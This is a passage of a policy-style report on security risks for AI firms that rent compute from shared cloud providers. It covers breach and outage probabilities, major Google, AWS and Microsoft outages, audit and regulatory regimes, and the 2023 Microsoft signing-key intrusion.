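Now suppose all five firms move to a provider with better security. The provider has a 3 percent chance of a breach each year, but a breach exposes every tenant. The expected number of breached firms per year falls to 5 × 0.03 = 0.15, but the chance that all five are breached rises to 3 percent, 3,000 times what it was before.

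The move cuts each firm's own risk from 10 percent to 3 percent. The firms have little reason to worry about all five failing together, because most of that extra harm falls on other people.

### Changing the assumptions

Firms in separate buildings don't really fail independently, because they often run the same operating systems, hypervisors and chip software. Suppose attackers have a 2 percent chance each year of finding a flaw in software all five firms use and breaking into every one of them before anyone repairs it. If each firm's total risk stays at 10 percent, the chance of losing all five is now just over 2 percent. The shared provider is still worse on this measure, but only by a factor of 1.5.

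A provider may also be able to contain a breach. If two out of three breaches stop at a single tenant, the chance that all five firms are breached falls to 1 percent, and the expected number of breached firms falls to 0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07. How often a breach is contained depends on what the attackers take over. A flaw in one customer's settings usually exposes only that customer, while a flaw in a hypervisor exposes the tenants of each server the attackers get onto. A stolen signing key can expose many organizations at once, as happened at Microsoft.

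Attackers may also try harder when one break-in could yield five firms' secrets. That extra effort would have to raise the provider's yearly risk of a breach from 3 to 10 percent before sharing stopped reducing the expected number of breached firms. The yearly chance of all five firms being breached together would then also be 10 percent.

| Arrangement | Expected firms breached per year | Chance of at least one | Chance of all five |
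|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, independent | 0.5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| Separate, with a 2% chance of a common flaw | 0.5 | 36% | 2% |
| Shared, every breach reaches everyone | 0.15 | 3% | 3% |
| Shared, two-thirds of breaches stop at one firm | 0.07 | 3% | 1% |
| Shared, attackers raise the risk to 10% | 0.5 | 10% | 10% |

### When the provider becomes the better target

Two Federal Reserve economists, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, worked out when an attacker should prefer a shared target. They wrote about financial firms whose AI agents rely on the same model, but the reasoning also applies to a shared compute provider. In a simplified form, the attacker prefers the provider once its number of tenants exceeds

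(C + P − c + v) / M

Here C is the cost of attacking the provider, P is the expected cost of punishment, and c is the cost of attacking one firm on its own. The attacker gains v from that single firm, or M for each tenant of the provider.

Suppose each firm's secrets are worth $100 million to the attacker. Attacking one firm costs $20 million, while attacking the provider costs $250 million and brings an expected punishment equivalent to $50 million. The provider becomes the better target when it has more than (250 + 50 − 20 + 100) / 100 = 3.8 tenants, which means at least four. If better security doubles the cost of attacking the provider to $500 million, the threshold rises to 6.3, so it takes seven tenants.

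Costs matter less to an attacker who mainly wants to do damage and doesn't fear punishment. For the most extreme attacker of this kind, the threshold in the example falls to 1, so even a provider with only two tenants is a better target than a single firm. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that past incidents understate the worst case, because most were attacks by profit-seekers who choose easier targets.

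They also consider an attacker who adjusts their effort, and find that the chance of an attack on the shared target rises in proportion to the number of firms using it. If the risk is 3 percent for a provider with one AI tenant, it would be 15 percent for a provider with five. The expected number of breached firms would then be 0.75, which is higher than if the firms were hosted separately. But this version keeps the provider's defenses fixed, while more tenants also bring in more money for security.

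These results are based on assumptions, not data on real attackers, and Nagaraj and Lee call the paper preliminary. For AI firms, the most doubtful assumption is that each additional tenant adds the same amount to what an attacker can gain. That seems about right for a criminal group that can demand a ransom from each tenant. But a state that wants the best available model may gain little from also stealing the second best, and it would probably have targeted the leading firm even if that firm had its own building.

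### Which harm matters most

If the main fear is that someone will misuse or publish a dangerous model, one theft may be as bad as five. The chance of at least one breach then matters most, and sharing a provider reduces it from 41 percent to 3 percent. Even if attackers raise the provider's risk to 10 percent, sharing is much safer by this measure. This comparison assumes that all five models are about equally dangerous. If only one is dangerous, the relevant risk is that firm's own, which sharing reduces from 10 percent to 3 percent. Five thefts could still be worse than one if a rival developer combined the firms' training methods.

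Loss of service is different, because customers of one failed AI firm can switch to another that still works. If all five fail together, customers have no working firm to switch to, so the last column of the table is the important one here. Sharing does badly in that column unless the separate firms have a lot in common. Insurers face a similar problem. They can pay claims because usually only a few customers have losses at the same time, but one cloud failure can cause losses for many customers at once, as *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) explains.

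For leaks of ordinary business data, each additional breach does roughly the same harm, so the expected number of breached firms is a reasonable guide to the total harm.

### Three large outages

Accidental outages are good public evidence of how far one fault can spread inside a provider. On June 12, 2025, Google Cloud's system for checking quotas and permissions crashed around the world. Google had introduced the faulty code one region at a time, but the code failed only when it read a policy entry with blank fields, and no such entry existed during the rollout. When an automated update later added one, Google's databases copied it to every region within seconds, according to Google's incident report (quoted in Willison, 2025).

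The control planes then couldn't authorize requests for any service, according to the network-monitoring firm ThousandEyes. The outage lasted almost seven and a half hours and affected more than 50 services, including Google's AI platform Vertex AI, although most regions recovered within two hours (BTW Media reported both figures). One tenant, the software-hosting company GitLab, had just under three hours of severe problems, according to its *Incident Review*.

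Four months later, AWS had a 14.5-hour outage in its Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the directory of network addresses that other systems use to find DynamoDB, an AWS database. Three copies of a program, each in a different availability zone, update the directory. On October 19, one copy fell far behind and overwrote a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date. That left no addresses, and staff had to repair the directory by hand. Running the copies in separate zones didn't prevent the outage because all three were changing the same directory.

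Signal, Slack, Zoom and thousands of other websites and apps had problems during the outage, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*. Servers that were already running kept working, but for hours customers couldn't reliably start new ones. An AI training run might have continued, while a chatbot that needed more servers for the morning's traffic could have struggled. Database copies in other regions still worked, but some customers couldn't sign in to AWS's management website there because part of the login system depended on the Virginia region.

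On November 12, 2026, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed. The outage reached 74 countries, according to *Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours* (Stanciuc, 2026), and cut off 450 million users, according to *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026). An update in July had introduced a bug that made servers freeze under heavy load. Microsoft's tests missed the bug because they focused on machines with fewer processor cores, where the problem was milder (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*).

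Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that together triggered the bug: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved onto the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. When some servers froze, the system automatically sent their traffic to others, which then froze too. More than 80 percent eventually stopped responding. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) uses traffic data from outside Microsoft to show that email traffic collapsed worldwide within about 20 minutes and returned to normal after almost 18 hours. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* puts the full disruption at almost 24 hours, based on Microsoft's own times.

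*Friday the 13th delivers tech horror show* (Mawson, 2026) reported that Claude and ChatGPT failed intermittently during the outage because of their connections to Microsoft 365. The problem was in Microsoft's office services rather than in rented AI servers, so it is weak evidence about how an Azure AI cluster would fail. But it shows that an AI firm can depend on a provider in ways unrelated to where its models run.

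### Why software faults travel further

All three faults had gone unnoticed in software already in use. Releasing updates in waves catches faults that appear immediately, but it doesn't help much with a fault triggered by an unusual event, because every region has the faulty code by the time the event happens.

Size also slowed recovery. During Microsoft's outage, phones and email programs kept trying to reconnect, which pushed connection attempts as much as 68 percent above normal and overwhelmed each server again as it came back. AWS's system for managing servers fell behind even after the original fault was gone, because it had to re-establish contact with so many machines. In one Google region, an overloaded database delayed recovery.

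Power and cooling failures tend to stay closer to where they start, though the drone strikes in the Gulf and Russia were exceptions. In July 2026, a cooling failure interrupted bare-metal and other services in one European zone for almost 15 hours (Google Cloud, 2026). In October, a damaged underground cable cut the main power supply to one of Google's three London zones, causing problems that lasted about six hours and affected banks, courts and hospitals (Haranas, 2026).

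Fast security repairs may make shared outages more common. The US Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, ruled out cyberattacks as the cause of a series of outages in November 2026, including Microsoft's. According to Deutscher, Clayton linked them to companies repairing flaws on a much larger scale, as AI models find thousands of new ones. This explanation fits Microsoft's outage only loosely, since the main bug dated from July. But when a provider repairs every customer's systems at once, a faulty repair can break all of them, and haste makes that more likely.

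Outages are better evidence about loss of service than about theft, because a crash can spread by itself, while a thief has to take control of a system and then copy data out of it. But the same shared systems matter in both cases. An attacker who controlled the software that authorizes requests in every region would have a good chance of reaching many tenants.

### Limiting the damage, and what it costs

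Providers can divide their systems into partitions so that a fault in one affects only some customers, but this works only if nothing important crosses between partitions. Microsoft had partitions, and its executive Charles Lamanna acknowledged that they "did not stop the cascading failure", because the system redirected traffic from failed servers to healthy ones. Teams and several other services escaped by moving to a different set of gateway servers, which Exchange Online could not do. A single partition can also cause a wide outage if many other services depend on it. In July 2024, trouble in one partition that AWS used internally disrupted several of its services for almost seven hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event*.

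Each partition also needs its own spare capacity, and changes take longer if the provider makes them in one partition at a time. Google's outage would probably have stayed in one region if the company had released the policy entry as gradually as the code. But gradual release also delays urgent security fixes. If a provider has ten partitions and waits a day between them, the last customers get a fix nine days after the first.

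Tenants can keep copies of their systems in other regions, which protected databases during the AWS outage. Engineers have usually chosen regions for speed, price and legal compliance, as Christian notes, so a backup region is likely to be worse on at least one of these. The expense is easier to justify for a service with many paying users than for a training run that can restart a day later. Haranas cites an estimate that a serious outage costs a business $1.85 million an hour on average. At that rate, a backup that costs $20 million a year pays for itself if it prevents about 11 hours of outages a year.

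Using several providers protects against a fault that affects all of one provider's regions, but it makes theft more likely. Suppose a firm keeps its model weights at two providers, each with an independent 3 percent chance of a breach. The chance of a theft from at least one rises from 3 percent to almost 6 percent. If each provider also has an independent 3 percent chance of being down at a given moment, the chance that both are down is 0.09 percent. A firm could therefore spread its released models across providers to keep them available, and store an unreleased model it considers dangerous at just one.

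Managing several providers brings other risks. Their security features differ, and *Systemic Risk and Vulnerability Analysis of Multi-cloud Environments* (2023) warns that managing each one separately can create new weaknesses. It describes a breach at Uber in which one stolen username and password gave the attacker access to the company's cloud services at all of its providers.

Moving between providers can be expensive too. AWS, Microsoft and Google, which hold about two-thirds of the cloud market, let customers bring data in for free but charge them to take it out, according to Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing*. The fee for moving finished model weights is probably small next to an AI firm's compute bill. Rewriting software that relies on one provider's tools costs more, and a second provider won't help in an outage unless the firm has already done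 that work.

Two providers may also depend on the same supplier. *Icebergs in the Clouds* (2012) gives the example of an application whose operator stores its data with two companies for safety, unaware that both get their network connections from a third. AI firms face the same problem when hyperscalers rent chips from neoclouds, because a firm's contracts with two providers can put its work in the same building. A tenant can ask where its machines are and who supplies the network, but the provider may treat the answer as a trade secret.

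Backup plans can also fail because too many firms rely on the same spare machines. If five AI firms use one provider and all plan to move to the same second provider in an emergency, the second provider needs enough spare chips for all five at once. AI chips are scarce and expensive, so the second provider is unlikely to keep that many idle unless the firms pay to reserve them.

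## What do certificates, audits and legal rules show?

An AI firm can't inspect every building its provider uses or read all the control plane's code, so it usually relies on an auditor's report. Coalfire, a security assessor, lists SOC 2 and ISO 27001 among the standards that leading AI firms require of their suppliers. Plante Moran's *SOC 2 for data center compliance* (2025) calls a missing SOC 2 report "often a dealbreaker" for large customers. Both companies sell this kind of work, but the demand seems real. Schellman, another auditor, says it works with seven of the ten largest US data center operators.

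### What an auditor examines

SOC 2 is a type of report developed by the professional body for American accountants. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. FedRAMP is the US government's program for assessing cloud services that federal agencies use. The FedRAMP column below describes the program's older process, Rev5.

| | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 | FedRAMP Rev5 |
|---|---|---|---|
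| Who chooses the scope | The provider picks the services and sites, and any topics beyond security | The provider picks the parts of its organization | The provider draws the boundary, but must include systems that handle federal data |
| What the auditor examines | Samples of records showing whether staff followed the provider's own controls | How the provider identifies risks and chooses controls, with samples of records | Controls from a government catalogue, using documents, interviews, scans and attack tests |
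| Period | One date (Type 1) or usually 3 to 12 months (Type 2) | Three years, with a smaller audit each year | A yearly assessment, plus monthly scans |
| What a customer can read | A long confidential report that lists failed checks | A short certificate | A detailed package, mainly for agencies |

SOC 2 sets broad goals, such as restricting who can enter a building, and lets the provider choose how to meet them. The auditor checks whether staff did what the provider described, so a provider with iris scanners and one with ordinary badges can both pass.

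Because the provider chooses the audit's scope, the customer has to check what was left out. A neocloud's SOC 2 report may exclude the landlord that runs its building, so the customer may need the landlord's report too. The neocloud's report also lists controls that customers must operate themselves, such as removing former employees' logins.

Auditors who check a sample of cases usually catch frequent mistakes but often miss rare ones. Suppose a provider has to withdraw access from 1,000 departing employees in a year, and the auditor checks 25 cases. If staff forgot to withdraw access in 20 percent of all cases, the chance that the auditor sees no mistake is 0.8²⁵, or about 0.4 percent. If they forgot in 2 percent, the chance is 0.98²⁵, or about 60 percent. A 2 percent failure rate would leave 20 former employees with working logins, and a thief could get in with any one of them.

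A Type 2 report also requires several months of records. Volta signed its contract with Anthropic a week after launching, so it probably had too little history for one. Even at an established provider, a report covering January to June may contain little about a building that opened in July.

The provider hires and pays the auditor, and some auditors, including Schellman, also sell advice on preparing for the audit. Auditors may lose clients if they are strict, though they would lose their reputation if they approved everything. A clean Type 2 report is still decent evidence that a provider has an organized security program and mostly follows it, but the report can be accurate even if a spy could defeat every control it covers.

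### How FedRAMP is changing

Each federal agency still has to decide whether a FedRAMP-approved service is safe enough for its own purposes, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*. FedRAMP now calls its approval a "certification" because many people in and outside government believed that an "authorization" meant the whole federal government had accepted a service's risks. It has also replaced the labels Low, Moderate and High with classes A to D. Classes B, C and D roughly match the three old labels, while A is for pilots, according to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP 2026*.

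A certified service can have known weaknesses. Under FedRAMP's old rules, providers kept a list of planned repairs, but FedRAMP found that they mostly used the list to accept weaknesses for long periods. The new rules replace it with a list of "Accepted Weaknesses".

FedRAMP is also introducing a new process, 20x, to replace Rev5. Rev5 relies on written descriptions and a yearly audit, while 20x uses automated checks of the live system, according to the hosting company GovDataHosting's *FedRAMP 20x and new certification classes*. These checks should catch a setting that someone changes between audits, but they can only find problems that someone has written a check for.

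Some of the new rules make certificates harder to compare. FedRAMP has removed most of the values it used to set in its controls and now lets providers choose their own. Two certified providers may therefore follow the same rule with different deadlines or limits, and a customer has to read both packages to find out.

### NCC Group's review of Nitro

AWS also paid for a closer review of one system, Nitro, the platform meant to keep AWS staff out of customers' machines. In late 2022 it hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to examine Nitro's design. The findings appeared in *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) in May 2023.

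*AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, by AWS vice president Liguori, lists the seven claims that NCC Group examined. Five cover the limits on logins, stored data and administrative commands that AWS also describes in its own documents. The other two are that employees can't read encrypted data that customers send over the network, and that hosts run only tested, signed software from an approved release service.

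NCC Group found "no gaps" in the design that would undermine these claims. This is useful evidence because a design with a hidden administrator login would have failed the review, and because NCC Group has a reputation to protect. However, AWS chose which claims to have reviewed and paid for the work.

In an architecture review, reviewers assess whether a system would have certain properties if its owner built it as described. They can't rule out a programming mistake in the hypervisor or a server that differs from the design. They also depend on the client to describe the system completely.

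The claims are also narrow. They mostly concern AWS employees and don't cover a hostile tenant who breaks through the hypervisor or a thief who steals the customer's password. The claims about network disks and traffic apply only to encrypted data.

AWS has changed Nitro since then, for example by adding the isolation engine on its Graviton5 servers. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2024), released in March of that year, is the same review translated into French, German and Italian. The Amsterdam researchers later attacked real Nitro servers and failed to read other customers' data, but they were testing the separation between tenants. A more direct test of the staff-access claims would have someone with an AWS engineer's privileges try to reach a customer's data, but apparently nobody has published one.

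### Where common standards don't fit AI data centers

The standards behind these audits are older than today's AI clusters. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared standards including SOC 2, ISO 27001 and the government catalogue that FedRAMP Rev5 uses with the needs of a site that trains frontier models for a single owner. It concluded that they work well in the settings they were written for but in several ways don't fit AI training.

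One gap is traffic inside the cluster. Ordinary security measures monitor the edge of a network and inspect data at certain points within it. In a training cluster, most data moves between chips too fast to inspect practically, and the networks connecting the chips often have no place to inspect it. The operator may therefore be unable to install the inspection points an auditor usually asks for, but can still monitor data leaving the cluster. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from NIST, suggest that some high-security sites could limit how fast data enters and leaves.

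Another gap concerns *checkpoints*, copies of an unfinished model that a training run saves so it can resume after a failure. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in large AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, so developers need these copies. But attackers could steal or alter them. The think tank found that existing standards don't adequately cover access to checkpoints or protection against tampering. A provider following a general standard might treat them like ordinary backups.

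The think tank also worries about the small management computers built into servers, which let staff restart and repair machines remotely. An intruder who takes over the management network may be able to spread through a whole cluster. In a shared data center, the management network may also connect to machines that serve other tenants. The think tank recommends giving this network the strictest protection on the site.

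To close these gaps, the think tank proposes starting with the strictest version of the government catalogue and adding requirements for AI, rather than writing a completely new set of rules. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from another think tank, IAPS, had called for NIST to write a dedicated standard. NIST's draft is a step toward one, but it leaves buildings, power and cooling, staff and suppliers to other work. Public comments on the draft closed in September 2026. Until NIST or another body finishes a standard, AI firms and providers have to write their own lists of requirements, and auditors can't easily compare one provider's list with another's.

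Guo and Tomlinson also criticize traditional audits for relying on "point-in-time snapshots" while AI systems change constantly. They recommend automatically logging every time someone or something handles data. These logs would help investigators trace a theft, as long as the intruder couldn't alter them.

### Which duties are law in the European Union

EU data centers fall under two general laws, the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, according to Travers Smith's *Too Big to Ignore*. NIS2 requires cloud and data center companies to manage their security risks and report serious incidents. Directives take effect through national laws, so enforcement depends partly on the country.

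Providers that are important to banks face closer supervision. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has let three EU financial regulators name critical technology providers and supervise them directly, according to Insurance Journal (2025). They named 19 in November 2025. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025), from the EU's financial markets regulator, includes AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and the data center landlord Equinix, but no neocloud. The total was still 19 in July 2026, according to the law firm Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. According to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, these companies must pay for their oversight and submit to joint examinations.

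Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models, rather than their compute providers, to adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. A developer that rents its computers therefore has to get some of that protection through its contracts.

### Which duties are law in the United Kingdom

The UK brought AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle under similar financial supervision on July 13, 2026, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* explains that regulators can require them to rehearse failures, report incidents and accept outside reviews. The supervision covers only their services to the financial sector. An AI firm may benefit if a bank's regulator makes a provider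 repair a control plane that the firm and the bank share, but nobody supervises the AI cluster itself under this law.

Cloud providers already have wider duties under regulations from 2018. They must take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures and report incidents that significantly disrupt their services. If an intruder copied a model without disrupting services, the provider might not have to report the theft under these rules.

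The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would narrow that gap. According to the government's *Summary of the Bill*, companies would also have to report breaches that could have a significant impact, giving a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. Providers would have to notify any customers who were probably affected, which would help an AI firm that cannot see the provider's logs.

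The bill would also give data centers security duties. The government designated data centers critical national infrastructure in September 2024, according to *Data centres*, a briefing for members of Parliament by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026). That designation didn't create minimum security requirements (*UK plans major cyber security reforms*, by the law firm Freshfields). The new duties would apply to data centers above 1 megawatt, or above 10 megawatts if a company uses the site only for itself.

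The bill had not become law by the end of November 2026. The House of Lords was due to consider it again on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after it passes, the data center and reporting duties will need further regulations before they take effect.

### What the US government requires

FedRAMP applies to cloud services sold to federal agencies, not to a cluster that a private AI firm rents to train its own models. Large providers often have separate regions for government customers, so a tenant in an ordinary region should check that a certificate covers the machines it rents.

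FedRAMP's new rules took effect on July 4, 2026, but providers with older certifications don't have to follow most of them until 2027. Under the schedule in FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), the 20x process opened for class A in early August and for classes B and C at the end of the month. FedRAMP will stop issuing new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027, and existing ones will last until at least the end of 2028. An AI firm may therefore have to compare certificates from both processes for about two years.

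Outside government work, US AI firms have mostly made voluntary commitments to security. RAND questions whether these are enough, because competition gives firms a reason to skimp on security. It also warns that strict rules could shut out small companies. None of the laws on providers in the three places sets a standard for protecting model weights against a named level of attacker, which is a weakness for AI firms.

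### Better evidence than a certificate

Customers would learn more from a published attack exercise than from another certificate. The write-up should include the testers' starting point (such as a rented account or an employee's laptop), their goal, how long they had and whether the defenders noticed. The Amsterdam researchers gave most of these details for their attacks on Google Cloud and AWS.

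It takes many failed attacks to show that a break-in is very unlikely. Suppose ten equally skilled teams attack a provider independently and all fail. If each team had a 26 percent chance of success, all ten would still fail about 5 percent of the time (0.74¹⁰). The result would be strong evidence against an easy break-in, but it wouldn't show that the chance was as low as 1 percent.

Regulators already require some tests of this kind. Under DORA, large financial firms must have testers imitate real attackers against live systems at least every three years, and the tests can include a cloud provider's systems. The results normally stay confidential. FedRAMP runs a much narrower test and publishes the results. Every quarter, it tests the inboxes that providers must keep for security messages. This checks a provider's behavior rather than its paperwork, but only whether it responds to a warning.

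Programs that pay researchers for finding flaws bring in people the provider didn't choose. The number of flaws they find is hard to interpret because it depends on how many people looked and which systems they could attack. A large reward that nobody claims after years of serious attempts is better evidence of security. Still, a state could pay researchers more for a flaw than the provider does, and the programs don't test the insider threat because their rules normally forbid bribing employees or breaking into buildings.

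Independent reviews of break-ins can fill some of that gap. An outside investigator can establish how the intruders got in, how long they stayed and which controls failed, as a US government board tried to do after hackers stole Microsoft's signing key. Providers often publish detailed accounts of their own outages, but they decide what to leave out. Outside reviews cover only break-ins that somebody noticed, so a provider with poor monitoring may have fewer reviews than one that catches its intruders.

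## What have breaches at the large providers shown?

In May and June 2023, hackers read the email of senior US officials with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a group of US officials and private experts, investigated major cyber incidents for the government. For this review, it questioned 20 organizations, including Microsoft, Microsoft's main competitors and some of the victims.

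The hackers belonged to Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a group with ties to the Chinese government. They got into mailboxes at 22 organizations and into 503 related personal accounts. Their victims included the commerce secretary, the US ambassador to China and a member of Congress. They had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

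### How a consumer key opened business mailboxes

Microsoft has separate login systems for consumers and organizations, each with its own signing keys. A token signed with a consumer key should open only consumer accounts. Customers had asked for a single list of valid keys, so Microsoft published one covering both systems, but it did not properly update the code libraries that services used to check tokens. As a result, some services, including business email, accepted a valid key without checking which system it came from.

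The Board found that the hackers could use the stolen key and this flaw to open "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world". They needed no passwords. The key could also have worked on other Microsoft cloud applications and on other companies' applications that rely on Microsoft logins. Microsoft said, based on its logs, that the hackers used the key only for email.

The key should have been useless by then, because Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. The company had automated key replacement in its system for organizations, but staff still replaced consumer keys by hand, and not often. In 2021 Microsoft linked a major cloud outage to this manual work and stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. Stopping avoided further outages but left the old key in use for two more years, and Microsoft had no alarm to alert staff to the age of active keys.

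An email theft like this would threaten an AI firm's training methods more than its model weights, because researchers discuss methods by email and weights are far too large to send that way. A mailbox may also contain passwords or other details that help an intruder get into the systems that store the weights.

### How a customer noticed

The State Department's security team noticed odd activity in its mail system on June 15, 2023. The next day it received several alerts from a rule its staff had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule used a log of mailbox access to spot applications behaving unusually. It had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft.

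Microsoft included that log only in a premium license. According to the Board, few if any of the other victims had bought it, and few organizations with access to the log studied it closely. The State Department had spent three years learning to recognize unusual access to its mailboxes. A small AI firm with the same license would probably have missed the intrusion.

Microsoft hadn't detected the intrusion on its own. It first assumed the hackers had stolen passwords or broken into someone's device, and it took ten days to discover that they were forging tokens. British investigators, following Microsoft's early advice, spent two days collecting victims' phones and other devices. Microsoft then cancelled the key and blocked the method. The hackers almost immediately began sending fake messages to try to get back in, which suggests the repair worked.

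Sharing a provider let one stolen key expose customers around the world, which could not have happened if each had run its own mail server with its own keys. But sharing also meant that the State Department's alarm protected other customers. The alarm led Microsoft to 21 other breached organizations, and Microsoft shut the hackers out of all of them at once.

Victims without the premium log couldn't find out what had happened before the breach was discovered. Microsoft turned the log on for them but had no earlier records to give them. It first told the Commerce Department that the hackers had taken data on June 21, but logs it supplied later showed access from June 6. Congressman Don Bacon thought Microsoft's email telling him to change his password might be a fraud. The FBI later assured him that he had done nothing wrong. He could hardly have prevented the theft, since the fault was entirely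 in Microsoft's layer.

### A theft Microsoft could not explain

Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the hackers had obtained the key, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer able to break encryption. In September 2023 it published the explanation it considered most probable. Microsoft wrote that a program in the signing system had crashed and the computer had saved a copy of its memory, including the key. Someone had then moved the copy to the ordinary company network, where the hackers had reached it through an engineer's account.

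Soon afterward, Microsoft realized that it had found no such copy containing the key. It took six months to correct its public account, and did so only after the Board asked repeatedly. Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who thought Microsoft had found the cause might also think it had fixed it. When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had got the key.

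The hackers had been inside Microsoft's network before. In 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a telecommunications software firm. Microsoft believes the group had already hacked the device of an engineer there. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer a company login and let the device onto its network, and the hackers got in in 2021. Microsoft suspects that this break-in led to the theft of the key but has no direct evidence. Either way, a large company can take on the security problems of any firm it buys.

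### Why the Board called it preventable

The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It based this mainly on the number of ordinary measures that would have helped. The stolen key would not have worked in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys. If the email service had rejected consumer keys, the hackers could not have reached the State Department's business accounts. An alarm for tokens that Microsoft's own systems hadn't issued would probably have exposed the forgeries.

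The Board also compared Microsoft with its competitors. Google had redesigned its login system after a 2009 breach, part of a campaign that Google has linked to the same group. Where possible, the system records each login token in a database when issuing it and accepts only tokens found there. AWS gives each customer's users their own keys and derives narrower keys from them, so a signature authorizes only one specific action. Oracle requires each customer to sign requests with its own pair of keys. With the AWS or Oracle design, a thief could not use one customer's stolen key to pose as all the others.

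The Board's evidence about what Microsoft lacked is stronger than its evidence about how well competitors' controls work. It learned about those controls from meetings with the companies and did not report testing them. It also had no breach at AWS, Google or Oracle to investigate in the same detail. Still, it found that each measure it recommended was already in use at one or more large providers, so Microsoft couldn't argue that the measures were impractical.

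Microsoft had the money and expertise to secure its consumer login system. It had more than a billion customers and had already built automatic key replacement for its business login system. But the consumer system was more than 20 years old, and Microsoft had not given its repair enough priority. Economies of scale explain why a large provider can afford good security, but the provider still has to install it in every product, including old ones that bring in little new business.

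Audits might not have caught the problem. The Board found that US government security rules did not consistently require sound handling of keys and tokens. It recommended that FedRAMP update its rules and convene experts for special reviews of important cloud services.

### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, about four months after it disclosed the intrusion, and later assigned the equivalent of 34,000 engineers to the program. The table compares the weaknesses the Board identified with what Microsoft has since reported.

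| Control | Weakness in 2023 | Microsoft's later account |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing keys | Staff had stopped replacing consumer keys | Automatic replacement by September 2024 |
| Storing keys | Too little protection for consumer signing keys | Keys moved into hardware modules by September 2024 |
| Checking tokens | Different services used different code | One standard library checked over 94% of Entra tokens used within Microsoft by November 2025 |
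| Recording tokens | Services accepted tokens that Microsoft had not issued | Checks against stored records under way in November 2025 |
| Dividing keys | One key covered all consumer accounts | Many keys divided by November 2025, but limited scope for dividing the sensitive ones |

Shortly before the Board reported, Microsoft also stopped reserving detailed logs for customers who paid extra. This may be the most useful change for tenants, since the intrusion came to light through a customer's log.

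Microsoft reported that by July 2026, sign-in methods that resist fake login pages protected 99.97 percent of its user-device pairs. If there were a million pairs, 300 would lack this protection, and an intruder might need only one. The company also reported 98.7 percent "cross-boundary credential isolation", which presumably means that a login stolen in one part of the company rarely works in another. That would have made the 2021 break-in less useful to the hackers.

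Microsoft reported all these results itself, and its July 2026 summaries name no outside body that has checked them. Robert Joyce, who represented the National Security Agency on the Board, reported seeing "significant effort by Microsoft" to repair old systems and improve basic security (Joyce, 2024, *Cyber Safety Review Board*). This is a well-informed outsider's opinion, not an audit, and it concerns effort more than results.

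The Board had proposed that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirm every year which of the recommended practices each large provider used, and publish the results. CISA would also name any provider that refused to answer. For an AI firm choosing a provider, even a short list would be more useful than Microsoft's percentages, because it would cover the same controls at every company.

### Further failures at Microsoft

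In January 2024, two months after launching the Secure Future Initiative, Microsoft disclosed another serious intrusion. Hackers whom the US government links to Russia's foreign intelligence service had read some of the company's most sensitive corporate email. Nearly two months later, Microsoft said they had also reached source code and internal systems. The Board did not investigate this intrusion but took it as a sign that Microsoft had not yet corrected its priorities. Stolen source code doesn't by itself give access to customers' accounts, but it can help an attacker find flaws in software that many customers use.

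On July 23, 2026, the same month as its latest progress report, Microsoft introduced a flaw in Entra Connect Health, a service that monitors organizations' login systems. Microsoft discovered the flaw on November 9 and fixed it on November 19 (Faisal, 2026, *Microsoft Confirms Entra Connect Health Flaw Exposed Admin Emails and Tenant Data*). Intruders had used it to read administrators' email addresses and basic details about their organizations, but they could not change anything. The addresses could help criminals send convincing fake messages (Okunytė, 2026, *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data*).

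This was far less serious than the 2023 intrusion, since nobody got a signing key or read customers' mail. But it shows that a provider with a very large security program can still miss a new flaw in a login-related service for more than three months.

In a second case that November, Microsoft and some of its customers shared the fault. Azure API Management is a gateway that passes requests to a customer's other services, so it often holds the credentials those services require. *Azure API Management vulnerability exploited to steal customers' secrets* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Microsoft found a flaw in older versions of the gateway on November 18 and fixed it the next day. By then, intruders had stolen credentials from several organizations, including the Norwegian energy company Equinor.

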